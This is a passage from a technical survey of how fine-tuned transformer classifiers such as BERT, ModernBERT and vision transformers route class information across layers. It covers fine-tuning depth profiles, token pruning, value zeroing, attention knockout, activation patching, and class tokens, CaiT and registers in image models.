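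*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) reports the broadest test, with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, three of them encoders. Billa averaged the token states of each input and compared the averages at seven depths. The table shows each depth's share of the total change, where depth 1.00 is the last layer.

| Relative depth | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
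|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.1% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 8.7% | 17.6% | 23.9% | 41.4% |
| BERT-large | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 9.6% | 24.2% | 56.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 12.3% | 19.9% | 21.7% | 36.5% |

Billa also fitted a straight line to each run's changes across layers, where a positive slope means that layers nearer the output changed more. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with standard training methods, and the exception was a decoder.

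These runs include low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each pretrained matrix $W$ fixed and trains only a small correction to it:

$$W'=W+BA .$$

LoRA's matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow and have few parameters. For BERT-base trained further on masked-word prediction, the slope averaged 0.259 across five training methods, including LoRA, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The LoRA slope must therefore be within about 0.01 of the average, so the top-layer pattern also holds for LoRA, at least on this objective.

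However, Billa used objectives from pretraining and from methods for learning general-purpose text vectors, not labelled classification tasks. The objective closest to a labelled classification task is next-sentence prediction, which uses the classification token. It had by far the steepest average slope in BERT-base, at 1.089. All three encoders date from 2018 or 2019, and ModernBERT may behave differently because most of its layers have only local attention. LoRA may also behave differently on a labelled task.

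A large change in a layer also does not mean that the class first appears there. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) used representational similarity to compare the classification token's states in a fine-tuned BERT with the task's categories, rather than with the pretrained model's states. The correlation rose sharply from layer 5 and passed 0.7 by layer 8, so in that model the categories were visible in the token's state well before the last layers, where fine-tuning typically changes BERT most.

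*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) found a different pattern in sentence encoders, which produce vectors for finding similar texts. The last layer was far better for retrieval than layers 5 to 7, and further fine-tuning made the earlier layers worse. But the test compared vectors directly, without training a probe, so the earlier layers may still hold the information in another form.

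### Why the top layers change most

Layers near the output are closer to the loss and often receive larger gradients, so they might change most regardless of the task. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion:

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W_l\rVert}{\lVert W_l\rVert}=0.001 .$$

In BERT-base, the slope fell only slightly for masked-word prediction (from 0.265 to 0.238) and rose for the other three objectives tested, so larger updates near the top cannot be the whole explanation. The rescaling still lets small changes build up through the layers. But in the decoder Pythia-160m, the slope disappeared or reversed on three of four objectives and nearly disappeared on the fourth, so such a build-up does not always produce a slope. Billa did not run this test on next-sentence prediction, the objective most like classification,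 so the cause is still unknown there.

Many engineers set a lower learning rate for lower layers, which could itself produce the pattern. Billa's standard setting did this, but his runs with one rate for all layers gave the same pattern.

Dataset size doesn't explain which layers' attention changes most either. With Kovaleva and colleagues' settings, MNLI involves about 37,000 weight updates and RTE about 230, yet the last two layers' attention changed most in both. QQP, the exception, has a large dataset, but MNLI's is larger. Length of training may still affect how far down the changes reach. Merchant and colleagues trained the parsing model for 20 epochs, far more than the usual few for MNLI and SQuAD, which may account for some of the deeper change in parsing. However, the freezing experiment shows that parsing also benefits from changes in lower layers.

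Fine-tuning may also change the top layers most because they hold the most that a classifier no longer needs. Zhao and colleagues found that BERT's top two layers add little to the interpretation of words, and suggest that pretraining fits these layers to predicting masked words, which classification doesn't require.

Researchers could test whether a task needs what pretraining stored in the top few layers by resetting those layers to random weights before fine-tuning. If accuracy stayed the same, the task would not need it. The reset layers would change a lot during fine-tuning in either case, because random layers have to learn something before the classification token can use them.

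## Removing tokens and cutting attention

An intervention changes one part of a running model to see whether the answer changes, so it can test a claim that an attribution only suggests. GlobEnc's scores, for example, suggest that BERT finds the decisive words within its first few layers. If the classification token has also received all the information it needs by layer $l$, deleting all the other tokens after layer $l$ should leave the predicted class unchanged. The deletion is harmless from layer 9 onwards in the relay model and from layer 1 in the collecting model.

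*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tests separately whether the model needs a token's state, by zeroing that state, and whether the state is sufficient, by zeroing all the others. Deleting everything except the classification token is a test of sufficiency.

### Token elimination in PoWER-BERT

Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *PoWER-BERT*, delete tokens for a practical reason, to make a fine-tuned BERT faster. They score each token $j$ by the attention it receives from all tokens in all heads:

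$$\mathrm{Sig}(j)=\sum_h\sum_i\alpha^h_{ij}.$$

In layer 1 of the rollout example, with its single attention matrix, the columns add up to 1.9 for "good", 0.7 for "film" and 0.4 for the classification token. "Film" would therefore be deleted before "good". The classification token always stays, whatever its score. Deletion happens between a layer's attention block and its feed-forward network, so a word can still pass its content to other tokens in the layer that deletes it.

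The number of tokens to keep in each layer comes from training. Goyal and colleagues multiply the token with the $k$-th highest score in layer $l$ by a learned number $r_l[k]$ between 0 and 1, and add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal L+\lambda\sum_{l=1}^{12} l\sum_k r_l[k].$$

The number of tokens layer $l$ keeps is the sum of $r_l[k]$ over $k$, rounded up. For RTE, with inputs padded to 256 tokens, this gave the following counts.

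| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept | 153 | 125 | 111 | 105 | 85 | 80 | 72 | 48 | 35 | 27 | 22 | 5 |

The shortened model processes 868 token states instead of 3,072. Goyal and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for each task to keep accuracy loss within one point, so the speed-up is the result to compare.

| Task | Padded length | BERT-base | PoWER-BERT | Speed-up |
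|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 64 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 2.4 |
| QNLI | 128 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 2.0 |
| MNLI, first test set | 128 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 2.6 |
| MNLI, second test set | 128 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 2.1 |
| QQP (F1) | 128 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 4.5 |
| RTE | 256 | 68.1 | 67.4 | 3.4 |
| IMDB | 512 | 93.5 | 92.5 | 2.7 |

Deleting tokens also gave higher scores than using fewer layers at equal running time, by up to 16 points on CoLA and 6 on RTE. The upper layers therefore seem useful even when few tokens remain.

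The falling token counts do not show when the classification token finishes collecting information from other tokens. The penalty contains the factor $l$, so the penalty for keeping a token is twelve times as large in layer 12 as in layer 1. Deleted tokens also cannot return, so the counts would fall in almost any model. Some of the early deletions remove only padding. Layer 12 keeps five tokens although the classification head reads only one, probably because the learned values are assigned to ranks and the classification token's rank varies between inputs.

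Goyal and colleagues retrain the whole model after setting how many tokens each layer keeps. During those two or three epochs, the lower layers can learn to move content into the surviving tokens earlier. The accuracies therefore show what a 12-layer encoder can learn to do with few tokens, not what the original classifier did. Exits trained together with the encoder have the same limitation.

In a smaller test on the original model, BERT fine-tuned for SST-2, Goyal and colleagues deleted a single token in one layer and compared the predicted labels with those of the intact model. They measured agreement by mutual information. With two equally common classes, this is 0.69 if the labels always match and only 0.49 if they match on 95% of inputs. Deleting a high-scoring token reduced agreement more than deleting a low-scoring one, and deletions reduced it less in layer 9 than in layers 1, 3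 or 6.

This is consistent with a classification token that gradually stops depending on the others, but some decline is guaranteed, because deleting a word after the attention block of layer 12 cannot change the answer. Goyal and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between token states rises from layer to layer, so by layer 9 several other positions may already hold a deleted word's content.

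Later pruning methods let the number of tokens kept depend on the input. *Learned Token Pruning for Transformers* (2021) learns a threshold for each layer and drops every token that scores below it. A hard cut gives the threshold no gradient, so the method first trains with a sigmoid that only weakens low-scoring tokens. It then fixes the thresholds, switches to a hard cut and fine-tunes the model again. These models could show which inputs need their tokens in later layers, but the final fine-tuning adapts the encoder to the deletions, as in PoWER-BERT.

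### Deleting a token and zeroing a token

Testing the original model requires removing tokens without retraining, so the method of removal matters. *Learned Thresholds Token Merging and Pruning for Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that setting a token's state to zero does not remove it, because bias terms in the feed-forward network make the state non-zero again and the token still takes part in the softmax. If the classification token's query gives two remaining tokens scores of 2 and 1 before the softmax, their attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Ignoring biases, each zeroed token has a score of 0 and adds $e^0=1$ to the softmax denominator. Ten zeroed tokens therefore reduce the first weight from 0.73 to 0.37.

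Masking avoids this by excluding the token from the softmax, but it raises the other weights. For example, a head with nothing useful to collect might put 0.9 of the classification token's attention on the separator, whose value vector is short, and 0.1 on the classification token itself. If the test masks everything except the classification token, that token's weight on itself rises to 1, and the head adds the token's own value vector at ten times its usual strength. This alone could change the model's answer, even if the token already had all the content it needed.

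Value Zeroing leaves the attention weights as they were. To measure how much token $i$ takes from token $j$ in one layer, it sets $j$'s value vector to zero in every head, recomputes the layer's output for $i$, and compares the two outputs:

$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\!\left(h_i^{\neg j},\,h_i\right).$$

Suppose a token's state is $(3,\,4)$, of which "good" supplied $(0,\,4)$. If we ignore normalisation and the feed-forward network, zeroing the value of "good" leaves $(3,\,0)$, and the cosine distance between the two states is $1-3/5=0.4$. The actual method runs both components, so it includes the feed-forward network's response, which GlobEnc and ALTI leave out.

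*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tests Value Zeroing on sentences in which one cue word determines the correct form of a hidden word. In "The pictures of Martha [hidden] not disgust Anne", the cue "pictures" calls for "do" rather than "does". BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases before fine-tuning and 99% after. Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share of the total score in every layer than the other context-mixing methods did. Raw attention did worse than random scores. When the layers were combined by rollout, Value Zeroing's scores for the fine-tuned model correlated weakly with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation was 0.31, the highest in the comparison, against 0.19 for ALTI.

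The layer-by-layer comparison used probes for whether the cue was singular or plural. In the fine-tuned model, the probe's score, which is based on description length, jumped from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9. A probe that only guesses would score 1. Value Zeroing also gave the cue more weight at those two layers. This agreement is better evidence than the rank correlation of 0.64 between the two measures across all layers. Because the probe's score rises at every layer, the correlation only measures how consistently the cue's weight rises with depth, and any measure that rose at every layer would have a correlation of 1 with the probe's score.

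All of this concerns the hidden word's position, since the classification token has no role in the task. Value Zeroing would measure routing depth in a classifier, because it compares states rather than class scores. The usual normalisation would also remove much of the profile across layers. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applies the method layer by layer and scales the scores to sum to 1. Two words with distances of 0.2 and 0.1 then get the same shares as two words with distances of 0.002 and 0.001, although almost nothing enters the token in the second case.

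### Blocking attention in a window of layers

Blocking attention, also called attention knockout, removes a connection between chosen positions and leaves all tokens in place. To block the connection from the classification token to token $j$, the experimenter sets the score $q_0\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ to minus infinity in every head of certain layers. The softmax then gives token $j$ zero weight and divides the weight it would have received among the remaining tokens. Token $j$ can still pass its content to tokens other than the classification token. Blocking all the classification token's connections to other tokens from layer $l+1$ to the top has the same effect on its final state as deleting those tokens after layer $l$.

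Researchers usually block attention in several neighbouring layers at once, because the same information could otherwise arrive a layer earlier or later. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), for example, blocks attention to selected positions in the last two layers of a small reasoning model together. Blocking more layers is less likely to miss a dependence, but locates it less precisely.

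In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) apply the method to their model Laya, which uses a fine-tuned 28-layer ModernBERT-large encoder to answer multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option consists of a marker token followed by a short name and a description. The model computes one score from each marker, so the markers serve as classification tokens. Layer numbers follow the paper and start at 0.

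Khan and colleagues paired the option names with the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model followed the correct name instead of the correct description. They then blocked each marker's attention to parts of the input. The table gives results for 160 questions from option sets they had not used to select components.

| Attention blocked from each marker to | Layers | Model follows the name |
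|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 75.0% |
| Its option's name | 12–15 | 65.0% |
| Its option's name | 14–17 | 19.4% |
| Its option's name | 16–19 | 18.8% |
| Its option's name | 18–21 | 57.5% |
| Its option's name | All 28 | 1.9% |
| Its option's description | 14–17 | 90.6% |
| The text | All 28 | 71.2% |

Information from the name evidently reaches the markers in the middle of the encoder. Khan and colleagues had predicted that this would happen in the first third. When single layers were tested on all 320 questions, blocking layer 16 had the largest effect, 41 points. Blocking layers 14 to 17 together had an effect of about 51 points.

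A probe could identify an option's name from its marker with over 90% accuracy after the first layer, but the model's choices did not depend on this early information. Blocking the markers' attention to the names in layers 0 to 7 changed the choices by at most 0.6 points.

Information from the text reaches the markers indirectly, much as the verdict reaches the classification token in the relay model. With the original names in place, blocking the markers' attention to the text in all 28 layers left accuracy unchanged at 90.3%. The content of the text must therefore have reached the markers through other tokens, most likely the names and descriptions. However, one direct route stayed open through the two attention layers that Laya has between the encoder and the scores. Accuracy without those layers was 89.4%, so they normally contribute little, but Khan and colleagues did not test removing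 them and blocking the markers' attention together.

### Backup routes and the width of the window

The same experiments show how a model's reliance on one input can go unnoticed when another input supplies the same information. With the original names, an option's name and description point to the same answer, so either is enough to identify it. Khan and colleagues blocked the markers' attention to the names on 951 questions, once with the descriptions in place and once without them.

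| Attention to names blocked in | Accuracy with descriptions | Accuracy without descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 86.4% | 83.8% |
| Layers 14–17 | 86.5% | 61.5% |
| Layers 12–19 | 87.0% | 46.9% |
| All 28 layers | 86.3% | 12.7% |

The last column shows that the result also depends on the window, so the middle column alone wrongly suggests that the model does not use the names at any depth. The four layers that matter most account for less than a third of the full loss, because the markers can still attend to the names in other layers.

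A backup can also survive fine-tuning that seems to remove it. Khan and colleagues trained another version of the model on examples with shuffled names, and this version followed the misplaced name in only 11.2% of cases. When they blocked its attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the rate rose to 55.9%. The model still used the names in those layers, but the descriptions had more influence.

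These figures come from short synthetic questions that average 101 tokens, including the options. ModernBERT's local layers can cover most of an input that short but not most of a long document, so the results could differ there.

### Swapping states between inputs

Instead of removing a state, researchers can replace it with the state at the same position and layer from another input. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching, and libraries such as *pyvene* (2024) support it. Because both states come from real inputs, the test is less artificial than zeroing. *StateSwap* (2026) found that zeroing a language model's state, or replacing it at random, changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions much more than swapping in the state from a differently framed prompt. Some of the damage from zeroing may therefore come from the new state being unusual, rather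 than from the loss of the original state's content.

A swap can also test what a state represents. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. If one of its states holds the sum of the first two, then copying that state from the input (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should produce $4+5+3=12$. Neither input gives 12 by itself, so this result would be much stronger evidence than a change in the output alone.

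Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used such swaps on a BERT classifier that reads the classification token. The two sentences in each of their 2,678 pairs differ by one word. For example, "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. A model could solve the task by working out how the two words are related, then reversing the relation if it finds "not". If a state holds that relation, swapping in a state that holds the opposite relation should reverse the answer, and swapping in one that holds the same relation should not change it.

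Probes could decode the relation from the classification token at layer 3 and later, and the final answer at layer 5 and later. For the swaps, Geiger and colleagues first sampled 36 locations, including the classification token in all 12 layers. They then ran about seven million swaps at the most promising location, the layer 3 output for the changed word in the second sentence. In four groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, every swap within each group had the predicted result.

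In these examples, an ordinary word held information at layer 3 that later affected the decision, which again resembles the relay model. But the groups cover at most 9% of the data, and a search algorithm selected them because they fitted. Geiger and colleagues note that the encoder may store the relation elsewhere for other inputs.

Khan and colleagues copied states at each layer from a run with the original names into a run with the misplaced names, then measured how much of the correct description's lead this restored. A value of 1 means full recovery.

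| States copied after layer | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

Repairing the markers before layer 13 had almost no effect, because they attended to the wrong names again in later layers. The sharp change at layer 16 agrees with the blocking experiment. Copying the states of the text, the question or the descriptions recovered nothing at any layer.

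### The same tests for the classification token

Khan and colleagues' model predicts from markers, and the large swap experiment by Geiger and colleagues concerned a word, so neither study provides a causal profile for [CLS]. But their tests carry over directly to a fine-tuned BERT. The swap test would run the model on a positive and a negative review, copy the [CLS] state after layer $l$ from one run into the other, and record how often the answer follows the copied state. It never does after layer 0, where the two states are identical, and it always does after layer 12, so only the rate at the layers in between depends on the model.

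The table shows the predicted outcomes for the imaginary classifiers from the first section. The middle column covers the relay model in which the separator also contains the classification decision and the classification token receives it in layer 10.

| Test | Relay model | Relay model with backup | Collecting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all other tokens after layer $l$: answer survives from | Layer 9 | Layer 9 | Layer 1 |
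| Block the token's attention in one layer: answer changes at | Layer 9 | No layer | Layer 1 |
| Block it in two neighbouring layers: answer changes for | 8–9 and 9–10 | 9–10 only | 1–2 only |
| Swap the token's state after layer $l$: answer reliably follows the swap from | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 1 |
| Probe the token's state: class readable from | Layer 9 | Layer 9 | Layer 7 |

Deletion and swapping point to different layers when the separator holds a backup copy of the answer. After layer 9, the classification token already has the answer, so deleting the other tokens doesn't change the output. But if a different answer is swapped into the classification token at that point, the original still arrives from the separator in layer 10 and competes with it. A gap between the deletion and swapping curves in a real model would therefore suggest that the classification token keeps receiving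 information it already has.

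## The class token in image classifiers

Images are much more repetitive than sentences. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches becomes 196 tokens, and dozens of them may show the same sky or wall. In most supervised vision transformers, the class token is trained on class labels from the start, unlike BERT's.

Researchers have studied depth in image encoders with several kinds of training, and only some of these encoders are fine-tuned classifiers.

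| Encoder | Training data | Fine-tuned for classification? |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 | Labelled photographs from about 21,000 classes | Yes, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k |
| DeiT-Tiny, DeiT-Small, DeiT-Base, CaiT | ImageNet-1k with its labels | No, trained directly on the task |
| CLIP | Images with matching text | No |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | No |

In the first row, "B" and "L" stand for the base and large sizes, and the number is the patch width in pixels. The depth profiles of these models may result more from pretraining than from fine-tuning.

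### Class scores for patches

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the final classification head to every token, including the patch tokens, after every layer. If $E$ is the head's matrix, with one row per class, the class scores of token $i$ after layer $l$ are $E\,h_i^{(l)}$. The head was trained only on the class token's final state, so it could have failed on every other state.

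This readout suits vision transformers better than BERT, because each layer adds to a running total without rescaling it. Let $a_l$ and $m_l$ be what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer $l$ add to the class token. Apart from the final normalisation, the class scores are then

$$E\,h_0^{(12)}=E\,h_0^{(0)}+\sum_{l=1}^{12}E\,(a_l+m_l).$$

Applying the head after layer 7 gives the part of this sum accumulated through that layer. As in text encoders, this method can miss class information that a probe would find.

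Vilas and colleagues measure success by the rank of the correct class. If $k$ of the $|C|$ classes score higher than the correct one, the token's identifiability is

$$r=1-\frac{k}{|C|}.$$

With 1,000 classes, a token that ranks the correct class eleventh scores 0.99 even though its top prediction is wrong, so an average near 1 does not mean the token's top prediction is usually correct.

Average identifiability increased over the layers for both the class token and the patches in all seven models tested. After the last layer, the correct class ranked first for 60.7% of patches in ViT-B/32 and 72.6% in ViT-L/16. These final patch states cannot affect the answer, because the head uses only the class token. They probably contain the class because the same weights process every token, so a feed-forward block that moves the class token towards "zebra" can do the same to a patch with similar content.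 A model that averages its patches had the lowest rate, 52.1%. Its loss reaches every patch directly, but only the average has to be right.

In ViT-B/32, 95.6% of images had at least one patch that ranked the correct class highest, while the model classified 81.7% of images correctly. Vilas and colleagues infer that some patches in misclassified images still contain information about the correct class. That is plausible, but identifying the correct patch requires knowing the label. If the patches of an ambiguous image favour several similar classes, one of those classes will often be correct even if the model has no way to identify it.

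In ViT-B/32, setting all attention weights between different patches to zero reduced the share of patches whose top-ranked class was correct from 60.7% to 0.12%, about the rate expected from guessing. Part of this drop may come from the damage itself, since zeroing so many weights produces states unlike any in training. Removing the attention between the patches and the class token left the share unchanged. The patches can therefore build up class information from one another without getting it back from the class token. In this respect they resemble the ordinary tokens of the relay model, which hold the predicted class before the classification token receives it.

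The class became identifiable earlier in patches that show the labelled object, but background patches caught up in deeper layers. When Vilas and colleagues removed the object's patches from the input, the correct class still ranked first for 38.7% of the remaining background patches, down from 56.2%. Removing the background instead reduced the rate for object patches from 71.9% to 44.7%. The background alone can evidently suggest the class, so a background patch whose class becomes identifiable in a deeper layer need not have copied that information from the object.

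Vilas and colleagues also analyzed the attention and feed-forward blocks separately. The attention blocks contributed weaker class information, but in more tokens and from earlier layers. The feed-forward blocks contributed most in or near the second-to-last layer. In layer 11 of ViT-B/32, for example, one vector that the feed-forward block can add to a token raises the scores of rackets, tennis balls and ping-pong balls together. A peak just before the last layer makes sense for patch tokens, because the feed-forward block in layer 12 updates them after the class token has attended to them for the last time.

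Vilas and colleagues also use the class-space scores to compute gradients from each layer instead of from the final output. For each layer, they compute the loss of the class token's scores, then the gradient of that loss with respect to the token's attention weights in the same layer. The result shows which patches would bring the token closer to the class at that layer. The sum over all layers and heads did almost as well as Chefer and colleagues' method in deletion tests. Removing up to 60% of the least important patches did not reduce the accuracy of ViT-B/32 and sometimes improved it, which confirms that many patches are redundant.

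In some inner layers, linear probes trained with ten examples per class predicted the class more accurately than the head. But ranking patches by their probe scores did not significantly predict which patches the model's decision depended on. A probe can therefore read the class from a patch in a form that contributes little to the final answer.

### Earlier correct predictions after tuning on damaged images

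*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of readout to test whether further tuning changes the depth at which the right answer appears. Gao and colleagues started with a ViT-B/16 already fine-tuned on ImageNet and trained six more versions of it, each on 10,000 images with either blur or random noise at one of three strengths. They then tested the models on 1,000 new images.

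Accuracy on blurred images rose from 64.9% for the original model to 75.3% for the version tuned on the strongest blur. Tuning on blur hardly changed accuracy on noisy images, and tuning on noise hardly changed it on blurred ones.

For each image, Gao and colleagues applied the model's final head to the class token after every layer and noted the first layer where the correct class had the highest score. They averaged this layer number only over images that the model classified correctly at some depth. On strongly damaged images, the average first correct layer was earlier in the tuned models than in the original, with a larger shift for blur than for noise. The probability of the correct class was about the same in all models at the start, but it became higher in the models tuned on the strongest damage in the middle to late layers.

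Because of this restriction, the averages for different models cover different images. Tuning probably adds difficult images that the original model never gets right, and the correct class is likely to appear late for these, which would hide part of the shift rather than cause it. The average also includes images where a later layer replaces the correct answer with a wrong one, so the first correct layer is not necessarily where the prediction becomes final. Comparing only images that both models classify correctly at the end would avoid both problems.

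The first correct layer also depends on the other classes' scores. Suppose after layer 8 the correct class, "fox", has a score of 4 and "wolf" has 5. If tuning reduces the score for "wolf" to 3, "fox" becomes the prediction at layer 8 even though its own score hasn't changed. Tuning may also change the head so that it fits earlier states better. Training new probes on both models would show whether the class token contains more class information at that depth after tuning.

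Gao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for changes in the states. This small network rewrites each state as a combination of a few features. The similarity between clean and blurred images was nearly the same before and after tuning. This comparison used patches in the second-to-last layer, so the class token may still have changed.

### Rollout over selected layers

Class-token attention changes across the layers differently from the class scores. In *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (Im, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a small device uses DeiT-Tiny to choose which parts of an image to send to a larger classifier on a server. Im and colleagues plot the class token's attention in all 12 layers for a photograph of a polecat. The attention is noisy in the early layers, settles on the animal in the middle layers, and drifts to parts of the background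 in the final layers.

They therefore compute rollout from layer 7 to layer 12 only, which they call layer-selective attention rollout. Its row for the class token shows which positions the token draws on after layer 6, and they treat each position as if it still represented its original patch. Full rollout multiplies the same row by the rollout of the first six layers:

$$R^{(12)}=R^{(12:7)}\,R^{(6)}.$$

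The extra factor may explain why full rollout selects patches less well. Suppose the selected layers give three patches scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first six layers have already mixed the patches, so that each position is 40% its own patch and 30% each of the other two, full rollout gives scores of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. With scores this close, a little extra attention to an unimportant patch in the early layers could change the order. Rollout also overestimates how much the tokens mix, so it can blur the map more than the model mixes the patches.

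Im and colleagues chose the range of layers by fixing the end at layer 12 and varying the start. DeiT-Tiny selected 60, 80 or 100 of the 196 patches, and the much larger DeiT-III-Large classified the image from those patches alone. Starting at layer 7 worked best for most of the settings of interest. Over the main range of patch counts, the map from layers 7 to 12 led to higher accuracy than full rollout or the last layer's attention, and it matched or beat gradient-weighted attention without a backward pass. The same search gave layer 7 for DeiT-Base but layer 5 for DeiT-Small, although both have 12 layers, like DeiT-Tiny.

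These starting layers do not show the depth at which the class token begins to collect evidence, because a map scores well on the test if its patches help DeiT-III-Large, whether or not DeiT-Tiny used them. DeiT-III-Large classifies 86.8% of complete images correctly and DeiT-Tiny 72.2%, so at least 14.6% of images are classified correctly by the larger model but not by the smaller one. For those images, a map that perfectly explained DeiT-Tiny's mistake might select poor patches for DeiT-III-Large.

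Im and colleagues also note that full rollout concentrates on the main object, but earlier work found it less useful than last-layer attention unless the device sent only a few patches. Some of the object's surroundings may help the second classifier, as they helped the patches in ViT-B/32. Testing where DeiT-Tiny's own decision comes from would require deleting the selected patches from its input or blocking its class token's attention to them at different depths.

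### Early contributions and late insertion

Attention maps leave out the feed-forward blocks, which can also use information from earlier layers. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, traced these blocks in CLIP. A cross-layer transcoder is a trained substitute for the feed-forward blocks. At each layer $i$, it turns the state entering the block into a vector $z_i$ with few non-zero entries. It then approximates the output of the block in layer $j$ as a sum over that layer and all earlier ones:

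$$\hat y_j=c_{1\to j}+c_{2\to j}+\dots+c_{j\to j}.$$

Each contribution $c_{i\to j}$ is $z_i$ times a matrix learned for that pair of layers. A layer's share is the component of its contribution in the direction of the total $\hat y_j$, divided by the total's length, or $c_{i\to j}\cdot\hat y_j/\|\hat y_j\|^2$. For example, if two layers contribute $(3,\,0)$ and $(1,\,2)$, the total is $(4,\,2)$ and their shares are 0.6 and 0.4. Shares can be negative, but they always add up to 1.

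Most of the output for patches came from the layer's own features, but the last block's output for the class token drew on many layers. Several early layers contributed as much as the last layer or more. This seems to conflict with the view that the class token gets its classification information in late layers.

Chatzoudis and colleagues tested the shares by removing contributions to the last block in a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches. CLIP has no trained classification head here, so its prediction is the class whose text description best matches the class token's final state. The table gives accuracy when the substitution applies only to the class token.

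| Contributions kept | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original block | 61.65% | 43.12% | 80.42% |
| All layers | 61.31% | 43.26% | 80.54% |
| All except the highest-ranked layer | 59.91% | 42.78% | 74.86% |
| Four highest-ranked layers | 60.72% | 43.00% | 80.48% |

The ranking clearly identifies contributions that matter on ImageNet-100. But a high share for an early layer does not show that the class token received class information there. The formula for $\hat y_j$ has no constant term, so any part of the output that is the same for every image must come from some layer's features. The class token's early states are well suited to this because they vary little between images. Removing a constant part could also reduce accuracy by giving the final state an unusual value. Subtracting the average contribution over all images before computing the shares would show how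 much of the early layers' share depends on the image.

The real feed-forward block in layer 12 receives only the state just before it. If that state still contains information from layer 3, the transcoder may read it from layer 3, layer 12 or any layer between them. The shares therefore describe one way of reconstructing the output, and another transcoder might distribute the same information differently. They also do not directly measure routing, because the transcoder does not model attention.

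In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) argue that including the class token from the start requires the same weights to both guide attention among the patches and summarise the patches for the classification head, two aims that conflict. As a first step towards their CaiT model, they trained versions of the 12-layer DeiT-Small that add the class token at a later layer.

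| Layers before the class token enters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% |
| 2, 4 or 8 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 80.5% |
| 11 | 80.3% |
| No class token, patches averaged | 80.3% |

With 50,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.2 points, and results also vary between training runs. The gain at layer 10 is small, but the class token evidently does not need the first ten layers. Two layers of attention are enough to collect the information the classification head uses, if the model is trained with the token absent from the earlier layers. An ordinary DeiT may still move evidence into its class token earlier, since nothing in its training delays this.

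CaiT adds the class token only after the patches have passed through all their own layers. The token then passes through class-attention layers, usually two, which update only the token and leave the patches unchanged. With 12 patch layers and two class-attention layers, the small model reached 80.8% accuracy. The class token cannot receive anything from the patches before layer 13, so the model's routing depth is known without measurement.

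In examples from a small CaiT, the first class-attention layer focuses on the object, and the second focuses more on its context or on the whole image. The class token's query in the first of these layers is the same for every input, as in BERT's first layer, so if its attention still falls on the object, the patch representations must already distinguish it. The second layer receives the same patch representations, so its wider focus must come from its own weights and from what the class token collected in the first layer. Attention to the background in the second layer does not necessarily mean that the model has lost information about the object.

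### High-norm patches and registers

Attention to the background can also be misleading because some background patches no longer represent the background. In *HERO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) found a sharp change in CLIP's class-token attention halfway through the model. In a 24-layer version, attention maps are similar within layers 1 to 12 and within layers 13 to 24, but differ between the two groups. In two example images, attention moves to the main objects in the early to middle layers, then concentrates on a few background patches.

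Li and colleagues gave a model that describes images either the patches with the most attention in layers 4 to 8 or those with the most in layers 12 to 23. The model described objects better with the first set and the whole scene better with the second. The late patches therefore seem to hold information from well beyond their own location.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes patches of this kind. In a 40-layer DINOv2, about 2% of patches end up with state vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches begin to stand out around layer 15 and appear mostly where neighbouring patches look alike. A linear probe identified the position of an ordinary patch 41.7% of the time, but that of a long-vector patch only 22.8%. The original pixels were also harder to reconstruct from the long vectors.

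Darcet and colleagues then trained classifiers on a single token from each image.

| Dataset | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Birds | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Cars | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

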